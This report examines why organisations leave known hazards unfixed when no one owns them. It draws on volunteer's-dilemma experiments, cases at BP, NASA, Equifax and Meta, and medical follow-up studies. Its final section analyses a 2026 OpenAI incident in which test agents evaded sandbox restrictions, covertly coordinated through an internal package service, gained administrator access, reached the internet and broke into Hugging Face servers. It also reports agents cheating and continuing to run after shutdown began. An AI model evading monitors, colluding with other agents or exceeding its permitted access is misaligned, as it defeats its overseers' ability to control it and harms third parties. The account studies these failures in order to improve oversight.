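The light is more likely to stay out when there are more potential helpers. This is because a tenant is indifferent between acting and not acting only when the chance that all the others fail to act is exactly c/b, here 20 percent, however many others there are. With one neighbour, each tenant has a 20 percent chance of failing to act, so the chance that both fail is 4 percent. With 99 neighbours, each tenant is so unlikely to act that the chance that all 100 fail is still close to 20 percent.

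The game also has solutions in which exactly one tenant acts and the rest rely on that tenant. The light then always gets fixed, but somebody has to decide who acts. According to Diekmann, there is a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely.

Experiments support half of the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals do volunteer less in larger groups, but researchers typically don't find that larger groups are more likely to end up without a volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that larger groups were less likely to end up without one. Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, similarly found that people in need got help sooner in larger groups, and could explain this by assuming that some bystanders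 are altruistic and others selfish.

People can behave very differently from what theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) offered each member of a group €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At €5, the formula implies that nearly half of all groups of 15 should have had no volunteer, but all of them had at least one. So did the groups of 39 and about 100, though there were only two groups of each size. The groups that failed were groups of three, of which only 67 percent had a volunteer at €5 and 41 percent at €8.

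### What changes at work

The most relevant test used an actual job. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate user comments for hate speech. After the first batch, they asked for a volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone on the team got a €0.90 bonus.

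Between 51 and 55 percent of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Afterwards, 93 percent correctly recalled their team's size. Being in a team did reduce volunteering, since 68 percent volunteered when the bonus depended only on their own decision. In a further experiment, the researchers told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among those workers, 72 percent volunteered in teams of 3 and 55 percent in teams of 30.

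People who expected a colleague to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas a selfish player would have been less likely to. Hillenbrand and colleagues caution that something else may have influenced both the belief and the choice. But if the belief does affect the choice, people who doubt that others will act become less likely to act themselves, and staff who have seen many agreed actions come to nothing will be slower to take on the next one.

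These workers still could not talk to each other. In most firms, colleagues can ask who is dealing with a fault, and a manager can assign it to one of them. The volunteer's dilemma leaves out both possibilities, so it probably makes firms look worse at fixing faults than they are. Field evidence is needed to show whether assigning the job makes a fix more likely.

In other ways the model makes action within firms look more likely than it is. It assumes that any one player can deliver the whole benefit, whereas a technician who knows about a faulty part usually cannot order a recall. It also has a fixed end. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, and about two-thirds of those did so at the last moment. By contrast, people can wait indefinitely to act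 on a hazard record that has no due date.

Perhaps the model's least realistic assumption is that b exceeds c for every player. An employee who pushes for an expensive repair may annoy a manager and miss other deadlines, while strangers get most of the benefit. A self-interested employee who would lose more than they gain by acting does nothing, even when nobody else knows about the hazard.

### The fixer pays and others benefit

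The same problem arises between departments when one has to pay for a repair that mostly protects people elsewhere. Timing makes it worse. Marais (2005) explains in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that organizations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A manager who pays for a repair therefore sees the cost this quarter and may never learn that it prevented an accident.

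Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo describe an example in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, from an oil and gas company where they did fieldwork in 2016 and 2017. The company's engineers had tightened a standard so that every onshore rig doing a certain kind of well work needed a gas separator and a flare to burn off the gas. One regional unit had contracted for only a limited number of flares. Instead of changing the contract, its managers arranged a risk assessment of working on a well without a flare, which meant releasing the gas straight into the air. The well had so much gas that even the old standard would have required a flare. An accident in this case severely injured two operators.

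If cost is the main obstacle, people are likely to fix hazards promptly when repairs are cheap and leave them when repairs are expensive, regardless of how many people know about them. Paying for repairs from a central budget should then help more than reminding people of their duties.

### The hazard lies between two teams

Some hazards fall between two teams, each with good reason to think the other is responsible. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a severe accident followed an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. According to the official investigation that Monteiro and colleagues quote, TEPCO's list of risks never included such an accident. The company explained that head office did not record the risk in its central risk meetings because the on-site plant department dealt with nuclear safety.

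That division of labour can reasonably be defended, since people at the plant know the equipment best. But it left the company's most serious risk off the list that its most senior managers saw. Such a hazard can persist even if both teams work conscientiously, because neither has an overdue item on its list. Adding staff to either team won't help unless somebody is responsible for hazards that fall between them.

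### The label decides who must care

Organizations sort reports by category, and the category determines who has to read them. Monteiro and colleagues describe two production facilities that each had a safety system whose spare pump was out for repairs. Under the company's rules, anything that altered the operational risk counted as a "change" and required a risk analysis.

Staff at one facility classified the missing pump as a change, analysed the risk and paid for a temporary outside supply. Staff at the other filled in the forms and concluded that it was not a change, because the remaining pumps could still meet the demand. They kept operating for almost two months without an analysis or any extra protection, until the regulator noticed the difference between the two facilities and shut the second one down.

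The systems were not identical, and Monteiro and colleagues do not say which facility ran the greater risk. They criticize staff at the second facility for asking whether the situation met the definition of a change instead of whether the risk had gone up. General Motors' engineers made much the same mistake when they classified stalling as a matter of convenience. Where labels cause the inaction, organizations will treat similar hazards very differently depending on who filled in the form, and relabelling a hazard can bring a quick response without any new facts about the danger.

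### Repeated survival makes a hazard seem normal

People also get used to a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as expected and acceptable.

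A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a fault causes an accident an average of once in every 100 uses, the first 20 uses still have an 82 percent chance of passing without one. Staff who have watched those 20 uses will understandably feel reassured, but they have learned little about whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

Marais considers normalization of deviance a useful theory but a limited basis for assessing and managing risk. One difficulty is that people also stop worrying about things that really are harmless, and before an accident these look much the same as real hazards. If the theory applies, concern should peak when a hazard is new and fade without any repair or new analysis, and newcomers should be more alarmed than long-serving staff. The years of close passes between helicopters and airliners near Washington fit this pattern, though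 pressure to keep traffic moving could explain them just as well.

### Careful wording hides the danger

Someone who fears a lawsuit may avoid writing plainly that a product is dangerous, because a clear warning can later prove that the company knew. The next reader sees a vague note and has no reason to hurry. This cause is hard to document because there is no record of the warning that was never written.

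A related fear, about politics rather than lawsuits, shaped the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thompson recounts that the commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and that one of its chairmen later said a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". The report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which left out who had failed to share it and whose job needed redesigning. Legal fears could easily produce similarly vague wording. If so, records will be vaguest about the most serious hazards, where clear wording matters most.

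### Safety staff can advise but not decide

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist and one of Monteiro's co-authors, had earlier studied the accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and its Gulf of Mexico well in 2010. BP let local managers make most decisions about their own sites. Engineers reported to those managers, who weighed safety advice against production and cost without a senior engineer assessing it first. Specialists at head office issued guidelines but did not check how the sites applied them.

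Monteiro and colleagues found a similar arrangement at the company they studied. Its site managers were formally accountable for identifying hazards and managing risks, so in one sense every hazard had an owner. But these managers also had production targets to meet, and they could overrule or ignore the safety specialists. Staff who disliked one expert's advice sometimes asked another. When the company reorganized human resources, it made local personnel managers report to head office, but it had not done the same for safety managers.

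After the 2010 accident, BP placed safety specialists at its sites with defined rights to intervene and a reporting line to the top of the company. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia went further, recommending an independent technical authority that alone could grant exceptions to safety requirements and had no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Central control can overload senior managers and slow decisions, and people at head office may not understand local conditions. Monteiro and colleagues chose their company because it was so decentralized, so their study cannot show whether a centralized one would have done better. Their explanation still makes the distinctive prediction that the files will contain good warnings from safety staff, and that the hazard will persist because the person who could overrule them also had to pay for the fix.

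### The Equifax breach

In 2017 hackers stole data on 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications. The flaw became public on 7 March, and the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. According to SecurityWeek, Equifax's security team then sent the alert to more than 400 people, told them to install the patch, and held a meeting about it on 16 March. The vulnerable system was still unpatched when the attack began in May, and the attack lasted 76 days.

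The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) called the breach "entirely preventable" after a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republicans.

The US Government Accountability Office, which examined the breach separately, reported that Equifax's mailing list was out of date and that the people who would have had to install the patch never received the notice. Some of the 400 people who were emailed may have assumed that a colleague would install it, as the bystander effect would predict, but the experiments suggest that in a group that large, somebody who could help usually would.

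The House investigators also blamed the company's structure. They found no clear "lines of authority" for digital security, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). Silicon Republic's *US Congress slams Equifax for ‘entirely preventable’ data breach* adds that poor communication between the people who wrote IT policy and those who ran the systems had delayed patches. The missed patch was one example of a wider problem with slow patching, which Equifax already knew about and had not dealt with.

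## Does naming one owner make a fix more likely?

Naming one person probably speeds up a fix, but the evidence is limited. In the best test, a randomized trial on routine code review, work moved about a tenth faster when one person was named on it as well as a team. Most other studies compare cases that already differed in other ways, and several of the best-known ones measure who wrote a piece of software rather than who had to fix it.

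### A named reviewer at Meta

Programmers at Meta cannot add a change to the company's software until at least one colleague has accepted it. They choose their own reviewers, and often choose a whole team because the change affects another group's code and they don't know who in that group should check it. The bystander effect could then slow the review.

In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested whether naming one reviewer speeds up code review. They split 12,500 code authors evenly into two groups. In one group, review requests addressed only to a team went out as usual. In the other, software added one named person to these requests, picked at random from the three colleagues it ranked as most suitable. Changes in the second group spent 11.6 percent less time in review, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

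Rigby and colleagues also measured how long reviewers spent looking at each change, in case faster reviews were more careless, and found no significant difference. One developer objected that people named for these reviews would have less time for other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer during the trial.

The software in the trial named one person and also chose that person for relevant experience, so a name drawn at random from the whole team might have helped less. In another Meta trial, the software ranked less busy colleagues first, and authors chose the top suggestion for about 20 percent of changes instead of 30 percent. They skipped people who had time but lacked the right experience.

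Code review is also unusually easy to assign, because it is short, it is part of every programmer's work, and the author is waiting for an answer. The owner of a hazard may need money from another department and may have nobody waiting for the fix. The trial measured delay, so it is weak evidence about jobs that might otherwise never get done.

### Abnormal scans and two recipients

A neglected medical scan is closer to a neglected hazard, because the danger is on record, the harm may be months away and somebody has to decide what to do. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked abnormal scans over eight months at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. When a radiologist marked a scan as critically abnormal, the electronic record alerted the clinician who had ordered it.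 If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the record also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard.

Of 123,638 scans, 1,196 produced alerts. A reviewer searched the patients' records for any action within four weeks, and the researchers called clinicians when the record showed none. They found that 92 alerts (7.7 percent) had received no timely follow-up.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
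|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert within two weeks | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No timely follow-up within four weeks | 6.6% | 8.7% |

The researchers counted an alert as opened if either recipient opened it. If two clinicians each independently had a 12 percent chance of leaving an alert unopened, both would do so about 1.4 percent of the time. The actual figure was 24 percent. Trainees account for some of this, since they worked in the clinic for a day or less every two weeks and left about half of their alerts unopened. But even after the researchers adjusted for the type of clinician, the odds that nobody opened an alert were about twice as high with two recipients as with one.

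The evidence on follow-up, which matters more to the patient, is weaker. The gap between 6.6 and 8.7 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). After adjustment for factors such as the type of scan and whether the radiologist had also spoken to a clinician, the odds of no timely follow-up were 1.99 times as high with two recipients. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 3.48, so the true effect could be very small. The result became significant only after adjustment, so it also depends on which factors the researchers chose.

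The comparison has a more basic problem because the second alert went out only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the scan. These patients' care was therefore already divided between two people, which could have caused missed follow-up even if the computer had alerted only one of them.

Seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned volunteered that following up the scan was somebody else's job. When the researchers rechecked the records a week after the calls, clinicians had acted on 46 of the 92 scans. A call to one particular person seems to have prompted quick action on results that had waited a month, but there was no comparison group to show how many clinicians would have acted anyway. The delays were serious because 26 of the 92 scans led to a new diagnosis, which in 11 cases was cancer.

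Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3 percent of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7 percent of those nobody had opened, a difference that could be due to chance. An organization that tracks whether its staff have opened a warning therefore learns little about whether anyone will act on it.

Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution publish a policy on who must act on an abnormal result, but they did not test one. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a 2021 review, describes interviews with 37 primary care clinicians, who blamed missed follow-up partly on uncertainty about who was responsible for it. They also blamed overloaded inboxes, which a clearer policy would not fix.

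A rule that names an owner doesn't help if the result never reaches that person. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (2009) reports that more than 40 percent of veterans with a positive stool test for hidden blood may not have been getting a timely colonoscopy. It says one important and preventable cause was that results didn't get from the laboratory to the clinician who ordered the test.

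Researchers have run randomized trials of a related measure, chasing overdue follow-up. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes two trials in which a computer searched health records for patients whose possible cancer nobody had followed up. In one, more patients received follow-up and their diagnostic tests came sooner. In the other, the researchers emailed the clinician, then telephoned, and finally told the clinical directors. Follow-up improved there too, although the effect was limited because some clinicians did not respond to the messages. These trials support reminders and escalation more directly than naming an owner. They also suggest that an owner will sometimes not act unless reminded.

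### Who wrote the code

Studies of software have much larger samples, but in most of them "ownership" means authorship. In *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined the compiled files that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each file, they calculated the share of changes made by the most active contributor and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5 percent of the changes. Files tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards when the most active contributor's share was smaller and there were more minor contributors.

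*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the pattern strongest in Windows Vista, weaker in the programming tool Eclipse and weakest in the Firefox browser.

One likely reason for the pattern is size, since a large piece of software attracts more contributors and has more room for faults. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, checked this in seven open-source Java projects. In one Eclipse project, the correlation between minor contributors and faults was 0.77, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. After adjusting for size, it was 0.47. In Log4J, a tool for recording what a program does, the same adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.59 to 0.31, a level that could be due to chance. Size alone had a correlation of 0.90 with faults in Log4J.

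Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the work on individual source files and folders in four Microsoft products. The correlation held in all four. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. The researchers left out bug fixes when they worked out who owned a file, because a buggy file could attract more people to repair it, which would make ownership look weaker. Including the fixes hardly changed the results.

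But the study measured bugs by counting fixes, so its data include only bugs that somebody fixed. It is good evidence that faults are more common in files whose authorship is spread among many people, but it cannot show whether a known fault in such a file takes longer to be fixed, which is what matters for a recorded hazard.

In interviews, people from Microsoft Office said their team discouraged strong ownership and had engineers work on many different files, but made sure that an expert in the area knew of and approved each change. Engineers worried about files that unexpectedly had several people working on them, but not about files they knew were shared. This suggests that scattered authorship does little harm if one person still has to approve changes, though the researchers interviewed only six people from Office and did not compare bug rates for the two kinds of file.

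### Bugs that change hands

Bug trackers offer more direct evidence because they record who is supposed to deal with a known fault. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* examined 450,000 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla and found that developers had reassigned between 37 and 44 percent of them at least once.

In *Not My Bug!*, Guo and Zimmermann (2011) studied why employees pass bugs on to others, using the full bug database of Windows Vista and survey answers from 358 Microsoft employees. Staff most often passed a bug on while trying to find its root cause. A crash that happens when someone clicks a button usually goes to the team that built the button, even if the fault lies several layers below. Staff also passed bugs on because nobody knew which team owned the component, the report was poor, teams disagreed about the right fix, or a colleague had more time.

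Early reassignment seems to help. When the first person passed a bug to a colleague and got it straight back, it was 16 percent more likely to be fixed than the average Vista bug. Staff said the bug often came back with better information. When two people were passing a bug back and forth at the end of its history, it was 4 percent less likely than average to be fixed. Staff said people were usually arguing by then about whether to fix it at all, and occasionally neither developer wanted responsibility for it. The late exchanges may therefore be a symptom of a bug that was already likely to be rejected.

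Some bugs were reassigned deliberately to delay a fix. One employee described teams that kept passing a bug around until it was bad enough for someone more important to demand a fix. An assignee who expects to become the scapegoat has a similar reason to pass it on. But on average, staff considered only 17.6 percent of reassignments harmful.

The tracker gave each Vista bug one assignee at a time, and some bugs still went unfixed. Employees described bugs "parked" with a colleague, sometimes only to make the team's workload look balanced. Having one assignee did not guarantee a fix, but the Vista data cannot show how much worse the bugs would have fared without one. The early reassignments also suggest that a company should let the first owner of a hazard pass it on, as long as someone always owns it, because the first owner often lacks the knowledge to fix it.

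Guo and Zimmermann proposed that companies assign bugs to a component, a feature or even a keyword, so that anyone with the right expertise could pick them up. They accepted that this might reduce accountability, and suggested that the tracker could assign a bug to a suitable person if nobody took it within a certain time. The later trial at Meta is a reason to be cautious about leaving bugs open to anyone, since requests to a group moved more slowly than requests that also named an individual. Having the tracker assign bugs would matter most for dull or difficult ones, which few people would choose.

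### A deadline is not an owner

Computer security has a large natural experiment with deadlines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. In November 2021 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by a set date, by default within two weeks for newer flaws and six months for those identified before 2021.

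Comparing how fast organizations fix listed and unlisted flaws would not isolate the effect of the deadline, because a flaw gets onto the list when attackers are using it, which is a good reason to fix it quickly anyway. A fairer comparison would look at the same flaw in agencies that had to meet the deadline and in similar organizations that did not. Even then, federal agencies might differ from the other organizations in staff, budgets and equipment.

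Such a comparison would still not isolate the effect of naming an owner. The order made each agency as a whole responsible and required it to assign roles and track its progress internally. If agencies then fixed flaws faster, the cause could be the deadline, the assigned roles or the tracking. To separate the effect of a deadline from that of an owner, researchers would need to compare flaws that have only a deadline, only a named person, both, or neither.

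Naming an owner and setting a deadline probably works better than doing either alone. Without a deadline, the owner can put off a repair for years without ever refusing to do it. If nobody owns the repair, the deadline can pass without anyone in particular having missed it, although a date can prompt someone to act even when nobody has been chosen, as in the timed version of the volunteer's dilemma.

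### Why accident reports cannot settle the question

After a disaster, investigators often find that nobody was clearly responsible for a known danger. That finding alone doesn't show that missing ownership helped cause the disaster, because investigators rarely study the hazards that never hurt anyone, and many of those may have had no owner either.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 recorded hazards, of which 20 cause accidents. Investigators look into all 20 and find that 16 had no owner. These invented figures show what the whole register might look like:

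| | Caused an accident | Caused no accident | Total | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | 16 | 784 | 800 | 2% |
| Owner | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |

Hazards without an owner caused 80 percent of the accidents only because they made up 80 percent of the register, so having an owner made no difference to the risk. The accident reports cover only the first column of figures, and those 20 cases would look the same whatever share of the other hazards had owners. If 400 of the 1,000 hazards had no owner, their accident rate would be 4 percent, against 0.7 percent for the others, and lacking an owner would seem very dangerous. If 950 had no owner, their rate would be 1.7 percent, against 8 percent for the others, and having an owner would seem to increase the risk.

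The General Motors and Washington airspace cases don't show how often having an owner helps. Nobody has counted how many other faults at GM passed through the same committees and turned out to be harmless, or how many had a diligent owner and caused a crash anyway. The case histories do show, meeting by meeting, how the organizations failed to reach a decision, which makes it plausible that an owner would have helped.

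Hindsight adds another bias. An investigator who knows that people died will look hard for gaps in responsibility and probably find some, because few organizations document every decision well. The same investigator might have judged the same paperwork adequate if nothing had gone wrong. Researchers can avoid this bias by classifying each hazard from the register as it stood before the outcome, without knowing which hazards led to accidents.

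A better study would start with every hazard that an organization recorded in, say, one year. Researchers would note which ones had an owner after 30 days and follow all of them to see which got fixed and which caused harm. If accidents are too rare for that, researchers could compare each hazard that led to an accident with several others that were open at the same time.

Either study would still have to account for organizations not assigning owners at random. Managers may quickly name an owner for the most dangerous hazards, which would make ownership look harmful. They may also do so for easy repairs and leave hazards that cross several departments to a committee, which would make ownership look more useful than it is. Researchers can compare hazards of similar severity and cost, but they cannot measure everything that influenced the manager.

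Random assignment solves this problem, as it did at Meta, but the number of hazards needed then depends heavily on which outcome is measured. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 2,300 hazards in each group to detect a fall in the accident rate from 2 to 1 percent, but fewer than 400 in each to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of hazards fixed on time. A large company could run the smaller trial with its existing backlog. It could not reasonably leave serious hazards without an owner for an experiment, but it could name owners for the less serious ones in batches, in random order, and compare hazards that already had an owner with those still waiting.

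## Which known problems have AI developers left without an owner?

OpenAI has itself documented much of what looks like a hazard with no owner. Its staff saw AI agents getting around restrictions more than six weeks before agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI has not said who was responsible for deciding how to respond to the first sighting. Several other well-known problems at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker examples, because either nobody had noticed the fault or somebody with authority made a bad decision.

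### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see what the models could do at their best. Some agents got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

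Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's handling of the warnings comes from the company itself, through a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

### What staff saw before the break-in

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that was only meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether the team recorded what it saw or told anyone else.

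That delay probably made the hazard worse, because a model in training can get better at whatever earns it a reward. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage in July. It believes that training reinforced the behaviour.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines on a network for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

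OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have thought that a hacking test would inevitably produce some suspicious traffic, which would be an understandable mistake. They also seem to have missed how far the agents had got, since agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before but responders reported signs of this only in July. OpenAI does not say who received the advice, who had final authority or who was supposed to keep watching the agents after the on-call shift ended.

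The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in and opened a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter access. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Testing resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or understand why communication between the agents mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, so the leaders removed part of the hazard without knowing it was there. On 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

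The July response was fast and dealt with the problem the leaders knew about, a compromised service. They had less reason to ask whether the agents would do the same again on the repaired service, because they had not heard that agents had been cooperating for weeks. OpenAI does not mention an independent check of the repair before testing resumed.

OpenAI did not know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, but OpenAI could not stop all the models at once, even though everyone agreed that they had to stop. It did not report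 the research models shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found one more version still running.

### Two employees' emails

In a separate warning months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

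The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. Staff also said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns.

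This looks like a decision to carry on rather than a hazard without an owner. The people who received the warning had the power to act on it, and they gave a reason for not doing so. That would count as a proper risk acceptance only if somebody wrote down which risk the company was taking and for how long. The emails may have concerned different tests from the ones that went wrong, because the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

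### What OpenAI has not said about responsibility

OpenAI does not identify who made any of the decisions between late May and 7 July, even by job title. It wrote that testing "resumed on July 7" without saying who restarted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff in June misread the evidence, had no authority to stop the test, or thought stopping it was somebody else's job.

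OpenAI also accepted slightly more responsibility in its blog post than in its technical report. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open that it was reasonable to set them aside. In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed to the incident.

An outside review did not fill the gap. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives the start as 7 July, which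 would also leave out the June advice and the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Either way, the review did not cover the late May sighting or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

People who could explain more may now be reluctant to. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been METR's technical contact and said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute, but employees who believe Korbak have a reason to keep quiet about problems they find.

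Official investigators may learn more. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. Internal messages from 27 June and 7 July would probably show who made each decision and what they knew at the time.

### Did the hazard have an owner?

On OpenAI's account and the reported emails, the four questions used earlier to recognize an unowned hazard give a different answer for each warning:

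| | Who knew? | Who could act? | Who had to act? | Who would have to answer for inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails, months before | Two employees and top executives | The executives | The executives | The executives |
| Sighting in late May | One internal team | Probably whoever ran the training | Nobody identified | Nobody identified |
| Alert of 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Whoever could stop the test | On-call staff had to assess it; nobody identified for the decision | Nobody identified |
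| Restart of 7 July | Incident leaders knew of the break-in, but not the message board | Whoever approved the restart | Incident leaders, for the break-in | Nobody identified |

The late May sighting best fits the description of an unowned hazard. A team found the problem, but there is no sign that anyone was then responsible for deciding what to do about it. OpenAI may have privately recorded an owner, but if so, that owner did not get the information to the people leading the response in July.

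The June alert was mishandled mainly because of poor judgement. The monitoring worked and the responders found the message board, but the staff whose job was to assess the danger misjudged it. An owner might have made the same mistake, but would still have been responsible for the problem on 28 June and would have had a reason to look again when Artifactory went down a week later.

By July the main failure was poor communication, which also kept the leaders from owning the whole hazard. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how the same activity looked different from each position. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would flag suspicious use of credentials, and someone running the infrastructure would see a faulty service. Each could handle their own part correctly and still leave the hazard in place.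 Similarly, at General Motors, one group of engineers knew about the loose ignition switch while others were puzzling over the airbags.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's monitoring systems now read its models' written reasoning and alert staff when a model seems to be misbehaving. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. OpenAI now expects those people to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which is probably its most useful change. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

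The test continued in June because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a test can continue after an alert only if somebody shows that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the strange activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert counted as severe enough.

OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a different tool had already alerted the company two weeks before the break-in, and responding differently to that alert would have helped more than better detection.

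The company also plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The plan covers problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so it should give a team like the one in late May somewhere to take its concerns. In August OpenAI described much of this as work in progress, and it referred to identifying the right teams rather than individuals, so a hazard could still have no owner.

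Singh would go further and require a safety team to review what research and security staff have found before any restart. That team could demand more changes or refuse permission, and the company would have to record its reasons. This review would have been most useful on 7 July, when repairing the service seemed reason enough to restart. But the power to refuse would not have helped much without better reporting, because the safety team would also have needed to hear about the message board.

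### Were the agents "rogue"?

Many accounts of the incident describe the agents as rogue. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this language hides managers' decisions. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, chose the safeguards, let the test continue after the June alert and restarted it in July. Starting an investigation by asking why the model misbehaved may therefore help the company present an ordinary failure of oversight as a strange new accident.

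They count 64 days between the late May sighting and the discovery on 29 July that one version of the model was still running. The agents' behaviour alone can't explain why nobody stopped them for that long. Blaming the agents would mean that nobody at OpenAI had to answer for the delay.

OpenAI says several things failed together. One was alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. The agents cheated, kept going on tasks that may have been impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. OpenAI also accepts that its safeguards were incomplete, because it had not extended its reasoning monitors to these tests, and that it handled the early warnings badly.

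There is good evidence that the models' behaviour mattered. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were acting unethically and refused to join in. Jackson and Ford report that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, so the choice of model may have made a large difference.

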